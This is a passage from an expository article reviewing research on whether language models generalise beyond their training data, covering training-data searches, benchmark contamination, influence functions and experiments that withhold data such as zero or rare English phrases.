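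They also trained two versions with an additional objective, one using helpful examples and the other using misleading ones. Both reached the same loss on ordinary strings as the original model, but they differed greatly in how often they balanced the letters. Because of the extra examples, the three models didn't learn from identical data, so this comparison shows only that equal loss doesn't imply equal behaviour elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment avoids this problem by comparing networks that differed only in their random seeds. These networks often differed in whether they could handle longer sums. The test sums were equally similar to the training sums in each case, so similarity can't explain why only some succeeded.

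Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result about in-context learning. In a simplified setting, for any model that learns from examples in the prompt, there is another that predicts text almost equally well but gets such prompts wrong. This is possible because long prompts of that kind make up a vanishingly small part of all text. Low loss alone therefore can't guarantee in-context learning, though the proof doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the second model.

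Distance from the training data still matters because it affects how tightly the data constrain a model's predictions. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines this as how much models of some class could disagree about a text at most a distance $\delta$ from the training data, if they all fit that data perfectly. They can't disagree at a distance of zero, and the possible disagreement grows with $\delta$. A success far from the data therefore tells us more about the model's inductive biases than a success close to the data, though this again depends on how one measures distance.

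### Whether one unfamiliar test predicts another

Researchers often test generalisation with a single dataset that differs from the training data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether success on one such test predicts success on others. They trained OPT and OLMo2 models on a few examples from one dataset, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task.

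The OPT model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one of the unfamiliar datasets and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. The largest OLMo2 model scored 69.6% on the second dataset, so it was possible to beat guessing. If similarity were defined by task type, we would expect OPT to succeed on both.

Models that do better on their training task usually do better on related tests too. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues calculated, at several points during training, how far each test score was above or below what the model's score on its training task would predict. They then checked whether these differences rose and fell together across tests. For some pairs of tests, the differences moved together in one model but in opposite directions in another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. The study covers only one kind of task, and the researchers couldn't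 rule out that the models had seen some of the tests in pretraining. Still, it gives good reason not to infer from one unfamiliar test that a model has a general ability to go beyond its training data.

### What a fair test requires

If people can choose the measure of similarity after seeing the result, either side can explain any success in its own favour. Suppose a model solves the ferry problem and a search of the training data finds no matching word sequences. A sceptic can point to a text with a similar embedding or, if there is none, to one with the same abstract structure. Someone who believes the ability is new can point out that no training document mentioned 48 passengers on a ferry.

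Researchers therefore need to fix the measure of similarity and the threshold before they see how the model performs. For example, they might count a problem as covered if the training data include at least 100 worked story problems with the same solution method. The measure must also leave some problems uncovered, and the sceptic must predict that the model will fail on those.

Suppose that the researchers write 200 covered problems and 200 uncovered ones that people find equally difficult. Three possible results would support different conclusions:

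| Score on covered problems | Score on uncovered problems | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Success depends on this kind of coverage |
| 90% | 85% | This kind of coverage explains little of the success |
| 30% | 25% | This kind of coverage isn't enough for success |

A researcher who tested only the covered problems couldn't distinguish the first two results, so an explanation based on similar training data needs to predict failures as well as successes. The covered and uncovered problems need to be equally difficult, because unfamiliar problems are often harder for reasons other than their unfamiliarity. Boglioni and colleagues' results suggest using several sets of uncovered problems, and the differences between random seeds suggest training several models where the budget allows.

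Researchers can use a model's own embeddings to make the predictions if they set the similarity threshold in advance. But accurate predictions wouldn't rule out a new ability, because the model may have had to acquire that ability to represent the problems as similar. To argue that the data already contained what was needed, a sceptic needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on what the model learned.

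In September 2025, Rogers said there was still no method for finding supporting evidence beyond obvious memorisation, even for open models. Sceptics using such a method would also have to decide which level of similarity in the translation example they accept. If a model then translated without the data they had named, they could still propose a looser measure of similarity, but they would have to predict what else the model should be unable to do and test that too.

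## What searches of training data have found

Some developers publish their training data, and a few others have let researchers search theirs. Researchers can therefore sometimes check whether a model did something it had not learned from its data.

### Bengali and the translations in PaLM's data

In 2023, the American news programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google program had started to answer questions in Bengali, a language it supposedly hadn't been trained on. The broadcaster confirmed to The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM. According to BuzzFeed News, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data, which is about 200 million tokens.

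Having read Bengali doesn't by itself explain how a model can translate it. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, therefore searched PaLM's training data for translations. They used software to find passages that mixed English with another language, then counted an English sentence and a foreign one in the same passage as a translation if their embeddings were close enough. They found over 30 million such pairs in 44 languages, including Bengali, with at least thousands for each.

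To see what the translations contributed, they trained small versions of PaLM on progressively less of this material. The table gives the models' average BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in the prompt. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, from 0 to 100.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
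|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No passages with translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual passages at all | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Passages with translations made up only 0.5% of the training examples. Removing them comes close to the difficult case on the translation ladder, in which no text connects the two languages. Without them, the smaller model lost more than half its score, while the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, lost about 8%. The software used to find these passages was imperfect, though, and could have missed a few translated words on an English page.

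The search shows that the television story was wrong, because PaLM's training data included both Bengali text and translations of it. But it doesn't show that the translations explain the whole ability, since the larger model depended on them much less. Nobody repeated the experiment at PaLM's full size of 540 billion parameters. The small models could also barely translate from languages with as little text as Bengali, even when trained on all the data, so the experiment provides little evidence about those languages.

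The search also led to better prompts. In the training data, French translations sometimes followed the label "Français:", while researchers usually prompted models with "French:". When Briakou and colleagues used labels in the target language, PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%, and its translations out of English improved greatly. The labels made no difference when the prompt included five examples.

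### Reworded test questions in Olmo 3's data

Rogers and Luccioni warned that a new test question may closely resemble one in the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open-data model, for such resemblances in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). They count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the task in the text is enough to solve the test question. The text may contain the same task in different words, a more general task, or the key idea. For example, one test question is to write a program that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained a program that did this by a different method and shared almost no code with the benchmark's solution.

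The researchers searched all the text used after pretraining and a random 1% of the pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes altogether. They compared embeddings to find the texts closest to each question, then had one of Google's Gemini models judge up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs the first accepted. Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate. So did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions.

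Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched so little of the pretraining text and the judge missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate. However, a check by hand found that the first judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates, and with this many candidates even rare errors add up. The recheck should have removed some of these errors, but if the error rate was still 1%, a question with 100 candidates and no real duplicates would have a 63% chance of seeming to have one. This does not undermine the MBPP result, since about 40% of the candidates in the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain, and a more cautious one is the 28% of questions whose single closest text was a duplicate.

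Developers do try to remove test questions from their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching strings of text. The researchers ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (13 matching words in a row) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4 (50 matching characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
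| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Filters can miss exact copies too. At least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The model's developers have since fixed the error.

### What training on duplicates does

To find out whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues further trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark. They then tested it on that half (the seen questions), the other half (the unseen questions) and a related control benchmark. They used MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries. The semantic duplicates were synthetic, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the model to learn from. For comparison, the researchers also trained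 the model on the non-duplicate texts with the most similar embeddings.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact duplicates (seen / unseen) | Semantic duplicates (seen / unseen) | Similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66% | 88% / 87% | 86–88% / 86–88% | 65–69% |
| ZebraLogic | 37% | 48% / 43% | 28–39% / 28–37% | 23% |
| MBPP | 46% | 63% / 49% | 55% / 54% | 49% |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact ones, and scores rose as much on unseen questions as on seen ones. The score on the control, another set of detective puzzles, didn't change. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalisation, because the improvement extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles, however, barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones made performance worse. Semantic duplicates of MBPP exercises also raised the score on the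 control, a programming benchmark called HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, so this improvement wasn't shallow.

Texts that were merely similar didn't help on any of the three benchmarks. This is evidence, though limited, that a shared topic isn't enough. The texts closest to MuSR questions had similarities of at most about 0.4, whereas the MBPP and CodeForces duplicates became common only above 0.8. The similar texts for MBPP were closer, but training on them and training on semantic duplicates gave scores on unseen questions that were five points apart, a difference that could easily be chance.

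In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on either 10,000 ordinary examples or the same set with 500 replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR questions. They used four duplicates for each seen question, a rate they had estimated from MBPP. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen questions than those trained without them. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse. The duplication rate is also only partly realistic, because the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions.

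The evidence that the gains don't carry over to other tasks is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing would score about 24%, so a lack of improvement may only mean that the puzzles were too hard. The control for ZebraLogic used science questions rather than other logic puzzles. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might learn something more general from the same duplicates.

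The equal gains on seen and unseen MuSR questions closely resemble the effect of practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. The duplicates may have taught the model how to approach MuSR questions rather than how to solve particular ones. Either way, a high benchmark score is weaker evidence of a general ability if the training data contained many questions of the same kind. But the experiments only tested whether adding duplicates raised scores, so they don't show how much of Olmo 3's original score came from the duplicates already in its data.

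### Common numbers and common phrases

Training data can also affect a model through something as simple as how often a number appears. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters whose training data, a collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile and compared the model's accuracy on the most and least common numbers:

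$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top }10\%} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom }10\%}$$

Given two worked examples, GPT-J got 36% of multiplication problems right overall, but it did 78 percentage points better when the first number was among the most common. On addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Its accuracy with 24 and with 23 differed by more than 20 points, although neither number is rare. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. The model got all of these conversions right when given 16 examples.

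This weakens Brown and colleagues' check, which found few of their addition problems in GPT-3's training data. A model may do better on a sum it has never seen because it has often seen the numbers in it. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. Their results do show that GPT-J hadn't learned a multiplication procedure that worked equally well for all numbers.

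In *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024), Wang, Antoniades and colleagues compared several tasks, using the Pythia models, which also trained on the Pile. They paired phrases from questions with related phrases from the correct answers and counted the documents that contained both. For a question phrase $q$ and an answer phrase $a$, they calculated

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{\text{count}(q, a)}{\text{count}(q)}$$

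If 1,000 documents contain the question phrase and 200 of those also contain the answer phrase, the value is 0.2. The researchers then checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to answers with higher values. They call a strong correlation "distributional memorisation", which doesn't require the model to have copied any passage.

The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 and grew with model size. It was weaker on MMLU, especially on questions that need reasoning, and fell as models grew. It wasn't significant for translation or the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memory for facts and on generalisation for reasoning and translation.

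The conclusion about facts is better supported than the one about reasoning. The study's measure treats generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so a model whose answers don't follow the training-data counts appears to generalise even if the answers are wrong. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, which is poor evidence that they had learned to reason. The translation result can be reconciled with that of Briakou and colleagues, because translated sentences can teach a model to translate without making it favour the phrase pairs it saw most often. Pythia's translations improved when the data contained more relevant pairs, and larger models produced more pairs that appeared in no training document.

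### Estimating a document's influence

Counts can show that an answer and a document are related, but not that the document affected the answer. The direct test would be to retrain the model without the document, which would take too much compute to repeat for millions of documents. Data attribution methods instead estimate the effect of removing a document, and the best-known ones use influence functions.

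Suppose that a document $x$ counted slightly more in training, by an extra weight $\epsilon$. The model's parameters $\theta$ would then settle at

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(x,\theta)\right]$$

where $L$ is the loss on a document and $N$ is the number of documents. If $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its answer, the influence of $x$ is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\epsilon$ rises from zero:

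$$I(x) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x)$$

Here $\nabla L(x)$ measures how the loss on the document changes with each parameter, and $\nabla f$ measures the same for the answer's log-probability. $H$ measures how sharply the total loss curves, which limits how far the parameters would move. The influence is positive if learning from the document makes the answer more likely. In a model with a single parameter, if $\nabla L(x)$ is −2, $\nabla f$ is 3 and $H$ is 4, the influence is $-3 \times \frac{1}{4} \times (-2) = 1.5$.

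Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Nobody can calculate $H$ exactly for models this large, so they approximated it by treating the layers as independent and ignoring the attention parameters. To check the approximation, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller set used for further training and trained the model again. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

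Researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two language models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution of a simple equation, and the models wrote out their steps. The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in the 500 documents that most influenced the model's response. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Missing data doesn't fully explain this, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents elsewhere in the sample contained answers to some of the steps but had little influence.

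The influential documents for mathematics questions often showed a method. For each of the 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included some that explained how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

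This is some of the best evidence about what models take from their data, but the 5 million documents contain only about 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining text. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied on rare documents outside the sample, perhaps including ones with the answers. They think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and they note that the documents they found were clearly relevant. They also chose question types that the models usually got right, so the result may not hold for harder mathematics.

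GPT-J's arithmetic depended on how common the numbers were in its training data, while Command R's depended on the methods there. The models were different, and so were the tests, since GPT-J had to answer immediately and Command R could write out its working. Both findings could also be true of the same model, just as a person can learn long multiplication from a textbook and still make fewer mistakes with familiar numbers. The Command R result supports Rogers's view that an ability depends on relevant data, but it counts against the idea that models find the answer to a similar question and adapt it.

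### Invented words

A model that handles a new case may have learned a rule, or it may be comparing the case with examples it has stored. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested these two explanations in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, using English nouns formed from adjectives. Adjectives ending in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those ending in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives ending in "-ive" or "-ous" can take either ending.

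The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and confirmed that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them appeared in the Pile. They then compared the nouns GPT-J selected with those selected by two models from cognitive science, each fitted to the words in the Pile. One model learns rules, and the other, an exemplar model, compares a new word with stored words.

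For "-able" and "-ish", both cognitive models made the same predictions, so these endings couldn't show whether GPT-J was applying rules or comparing new words with known ones. For the less regular endings, the exemplar model came closer to GPT-J's choices when common words counted for more. It matched 69% of them for "-ive" and 70% for "-ous", while the best rule-based version matched 66% for each. For example, the rule for words ending in "-tive" turns the invented word "pepulative" into "pepulativity", but GPT-J chose "pepulativeness". One of the word's close neighbours is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, against 26 for "manipulativity".

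The exemplar model's lead is small, and for "-ive" it wasn't significantly better than one of the rule-based versions. Hofmann and colleagues also argue that someone who forms "selfishness" by rule doesn't need to store it, so how often they have seen the word shouldn't matter. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that were common in its training data, even those with regular endings. The researchers conclude that it doesn't use rules for any of these nouns. But a network might learn a rule and also store common words, which would produce the same effect.

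This is a fairer test of similarity than most, because the exemplar model had to predict GPT-J's choices from the training data. It also shows that comparing new cases with stored ones can produce words nobody has written before. Janet Pierrehumbert, one of the researchers, says in Ravindran's *Q & As with Janet Pierrehumbert* that she had suspected that language models merely memorised their training data and repeated pieces of it, but that the study persuaded her that they generalise by analogy.

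The models don't generalise quite as people do, however. When 22 English speakers judged the same invented words, their choices depended more on how many different words follow a pattern than on how often each word occurs. GPT-4 agreed with them on only 44% of the "-ive" words and 40% of the "-ous" words, less often than GPT-J did.

### What a match can prove

Anyone can now search the full training data of some open models. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds long passages in an OLMo model's response that also occur, word for word, in its training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in a few seconds. It is fast because its index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can look up a passage much as one looks up a word in a dictionary.

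In one example, OLMo solved a combinatorics problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The search found, in the data used after pretraining, one step of its solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. This doesn't show that the model learned the step from that document. It could have learned the formula from many other documents, and the step isn't the hard part of the problem. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matches as causes of a response. They add that influence functions, which estimate causes, require too much computation to run on trillions of tokens.

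Failing to find a match doesn't prove much either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often fails to rank code's true source first after the variables are renamed. Each new name interrupts the matching text, and the short pieces that remain occur in many other programs. A search for exact words would also miss most semantic duplicates, as well as facts that a model pieced together from many documents, such as the coin's bias in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment.

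Even the location of matches can be misleading. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's answers to moral questions. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's intermediate reasoning and only 1% in its final decisions. The study takes this as a sign that the model wasn't copying its judgments. But a decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it, so it would probably contain less of the matching text even if the model had copied its judgments.

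### Naming conventions among agents

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can search the training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defends an experiment in which copies of a language model played a naming game. In each round, two copies each picked a name from a list. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't, then met other partners. After enough rounds, the whole population used the same name. The researchers call this convention emergent because it arose from local interactions without central control. This use of the word is closer to its meaning in complexity science than to any of the senses about scale.

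Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been reproducing what they had read about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer could predict that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also say that the experiment's rules made agreement likely, because players who matched kept only the matching name.

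Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this rule can also slow agreement across a population, since different pairs may settle on different names. When they asked models how many opponents they had, every response assumed a single opponent, so the models didn't seem to recognise the population experiments described in the literature. Populations also favoured certain names even when their agents showed no preference individually. A small group that always used another name could overturn an established convention, and populations of Llama 3.1 sometimes abandoned one without any such group, whereas agents that simply knew the best strategy would have kept it.

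The reply makes a convincing case that the models weren't following a known script, but it can't rule out that each agent had learned from its training data to repeat whatever had recently worked. If so, the agents' behaviour would be learned, but the population's convention would still be emergent in the researchers' sense. Asking a model to identify the game doesn't settle this, because a model can identify a game without using training data about it to play. Flint Ashery and colleagues agree that contamination is a real risk and say that it may make some other games unsuitable for such experiments. Barrie and Törnberg think a convincing test would need either a game that couldn't have been in the models' training data or strict control over that data.

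## What models learn when the relevant data are withheld

Finding relevant documents in the training data doesn't show that the model needed them. A stronger test is to remove them before training and see whether the model still learns the ability. Briakou and colleagues did this when they trained small versions of PaLM without translations.

The main drawback is that every change to the data requires training a new model. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) used two GPUs for about 48 hours to pretrain a model with 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3. Most of these experiments therefore use small models or artificial data, and large models might depend less on any one kind of text, as the larger PaLM did. Researchers also have to decide beforehand what to remove, find nearly all of it, and check that a lower score isn't simply due to training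 on less text.

### A rare English phrase

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" doesn't usually go with a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) asked whether a model has to read phrases like this to learn that they are acceptable. They trained small models on 100 million words of English. Then they removed the 2,448 such phrases they had detected, repeated some of the other text to make up the difference, and trained new models.

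The test had 2,027 phrases that people had rated acceptable and that weren't in the training text. Misra and Mahowald compared each one with four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a five days", and counted a success only if the model preferred the good version to all four. Models trained on everything succeeded 70% of the time, and those that had seen no detected example succeeded 47%. They put chance at 6.25% by treating the four comparisons as independent. Ranking the five versions at random would put the good one first 20% of the time, but 47% is well above that too.

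The software might have missed some examples, so the researchers tested whether a few hundred could affect the scores. They added 300 phrases with scrambled word order, such as "five beautiful a days", to the training text. This barely changed the models' scores on either the scrambled phrases or the real ones. In another version, they replaced all 2,448 phrases with scrambled ones. The resulting models scored 37% on the scrambled order and about 43% on the real one, even though only the scrambled order was in their training text, so something else in that text must have supported the real phrase.

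To find out what, Misra and Mahowald removed other material along with the phrase itself:

| Also removed | Number removed | Effect on the withheld phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases such as "the beautiful five days" | 15,781 | Almost none |
| Amounts treated as a single thing, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way" | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Enough text to make numbers as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | Large drop |
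| Text chosen at random | 571,874 | Small drop |

"The beautiful five days" differs by one word from the withheld phrase, "a beautiful five days", so a search for shared word sequences would rank it far above "five miles is a long way". Yet the model relied more on phrases like "five miles is a long way", which share only an abstract property with the withheld phrase, that of treating a plural amount as one unit. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were four times as many phrases of this second kind to remove. Surface patterns mattered too. Adjectives follow "a" far more often than numbers do, and models got worse when the researchers evened out these frequencies.

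This experiment shows that a model can learn a construction without reading examples of it. The result fits Rogers and Luccioni's broader claim that abilities depend on supporting data, and the experiment identifies some of that data. It tested only whether the models preferred the right form, so they may not have known what the phrase means.

### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng and colleagues withheld the concept of zero by training models on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, in which zero was never one of the numbers added or subtracted and never the whole answer. The digit 0 did appear at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. A careful reader could have guessed from this that 0 comes just before 1, as 10 comes just before 11. The test problems included 2 + 6 + 0 and 3 − 3.

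The researchers first trained some of the models on ordinary English. To keep arithmetic out of that text, they wrote numbers below one million as words and discarded any page that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=", though they left in common dates and times. About 45% of the pages remained. The model trained on them was much worse at predicting arithmetic problems than one trained on unfiltered text, which suggests the filter worked.

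No model learned to handle zero without examples. The researchers tested a model with 800,000 parameters and several with 124 million, with and without language pretraining. They also tested two open models with a billion parameters. Zero had appeared in the pretraining data of those two, so the researchers replaced all the digits with new symbols, and the models had to infer which one meant zero.

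A few examples made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems included zero, the 124-million-parameter model with language pretraining got over 60% of the test problems right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. The same model without language pretraining needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. Nobody knows what in the pretraining text helped. The filter removed symbols but kept words, so the model may have benefited from related ideas such as "nothing".

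When Zeng and colleagues withheld each digit in turn, 0, 9 and 1 were the hardest for models and 4, 5 and 6 the easiest. In base 8, where the digits stop at 7, the hardest were 0, 7 and 1. These results are less clear-cut than the paper's introduction, which describes zero as a special case and says that models had no trouble with other withheld digits. Models also tended to confuse a withheld digit with a neighbour. In one run without 7, 89% of the errors on problems containing 7 came from treating it as 6.

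The researchers suggest that models can interpolate between digits but can't extrapolate beyond them. If so, zero may be hard mostly because it comes at the end of the range, and the models' difficulty with it would be weak evidence about whether a model could discover a deep idea. Training may also have made zero harder, because no answer in the training set was 0 and the models learned to give that answer almost no probability.

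Discovering zero from scratch is a demanding standard for people too. Zeng and colleagues write that more than 2,400 years passed between the Babylonians' placeholder symbol and a formal definition of zero as a number. The models also had to answer immediately, and the researchers didn't test whether writing out intermediate steps would have helped.

### How many tasks a model needs to see

In the experiments on zero, the models had only nine other digits to generalise from. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how the variety of training tasks affects success on new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, $w$. The prompt gave up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers $x$ and an output $y$, the sum of the inputs weighted by $w$ plus random noise. The model had to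 predict the output for new inputs.

The researchers trained small transformers on a fixed set of $M$ tasks and compared them with two ideal methods. The first assumes that only the training tasks exist. It estimates the weights as

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $E_i$ is the total squared error that training task $w_i$ would make on the examples in the prompt, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is an average of the training tasks, weighted towards those that fit the examples. With the variance of 0.25 used in the experiments, a task whose error is higher by 1 gets about 14% as much weight.

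The second method, ridge regression, works for any list of weights:

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

where $X$ contains the inputs of all the examples and $y$ their outputs.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the models behaved like the first method, doing very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The turning point came between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Longer training on the same tasks made the models more specialised below that point, but brought them closer to ridge regression above it, where they solved new tasks about as well as possible. The shift to ridge regression is surprising because the first method has the lower loss on the training tasks, so a model that only minimised its training loss would have specialised.

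A smaller network reached the turning point between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Larger networks therefore needed a greater variety of tasks, at least up to a point, perhaps because they can store more individual tasks. Adding more text and parameters might not produce new abilities unless the text also becomes more varied.

### New tasks outside the familiar range

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks at random in the same way as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) withheld a whole region of possible tasks. Each task had ten weights, scaled so that the task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the models trained only on directions within a certain angle of a central one. When that angle was below about 120°, the models did well inside the trained region and worse outside it. Above about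 120°, they did equally well everywhere, even on tasks almost opposite the central direction.

In ten dimensions, the directions within 120° of a central one make up about 94% of all directions, so little was withheld from these models. Training on half of all directions, those within 90°, was not enough for models to generalise to the rest. The number of tasks mattered as well as their spread. Models trained on a few tasks memorised them, while models trained on many tasks from a narrow region could solve new ones only in that region.

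In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a model with 9.5 million parameters on two families of functions, straight lines and waves. Given examples from either family, the model identified the family and predicted well. Given a weighted average of a line and a wave, it predicted erratically unless one of the two dominated. It also failed on waves whose frequency was far outside the usual range. About 100 of the billion training sequences were waves of this kind.

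The three results are compatible because Raventós and colleagues varied the tasks within one family, while Yadlowsky and colleagues tested a mixture of families that was absent from the training data. Their model was trained on many lines and waves, but on no sums of the two.

These experiments also support Balestriero and colleagues' view that the convex hull is a poor guide to what a model can handle. The model failed on a weighted average of a trained line and a trained wave, which is inside the hull of the trained functions by definition. Goddard and colleagues' models, when trained on a wide enough range of directions, succeeded on the withheld ones, which are all outside the hull of the trained directions.

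When researchers test a model can matter too. Cagnetta (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained a small transformer on artificial documents about 512 topics, where each topic made some words more likely than others. The model at first improved on both the training topics and a new one. It approached the best method for an unknown topic, which gives a word the probability

$$\frac{\text{times it has appeared in the document} + 1}{\text{words so far} + \text{size of the vocabulary}}$$

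With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that appeared 3 times in the first 16 has a probability of 4/48, or about 8%. A model can instead store the training topics, which helps with those topics but not with new ones.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) reports a similar order of events in models trained on invented grammars. The models quickly learned which categories of word follow each other and applied this to withheld word pairs. With very long training, the larger models became worse at those pairs as they memorised the ones they had seen. A model that fails on withheld material may therefore have been able to handle it earlier in training. This is probably less of a problem for large language models, which usually train on the same text far fewer times.

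### Written reasoning on letter puzzles

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, applied the same approach to chain of thought. They trained models from scratch on letter puzzles built from two operations. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR, and the other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote out an intermediate step before its answer.

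| Change from training | Steps and answer all correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A new pairing of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| A pairing that includes an unfamiliar operation | 0% |
| Strings of three or five letters, after training on four | 0% |

Stray symbols in the question also lowered scores, and adding more lowered them further. In one experiment, the models trained on the two operations in one order and then had to apply them in reverse order. They got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, so the models could repeat the steps they had learned and still get the right answer. This is good evidence that they were repeating a familiar pattern instead of following the question.

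The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that sets an upper limit on a model's error on new data. The limit rises as the new data differ more from the training data, but the actual error need not rise with it. When the two sets don't overlap, as with withheld pairings, the limit is higher than the largest possible error, so it doesn't constrain the actual error.

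Goedecke objects in the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that the main model had only about 600,000 parameters, too few for the kind of reasoning in question. The post also argues that applying fixed operations is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or notice that it has taken a wrong turn. Goedecke adds that people also reason badly outside the fields they know.

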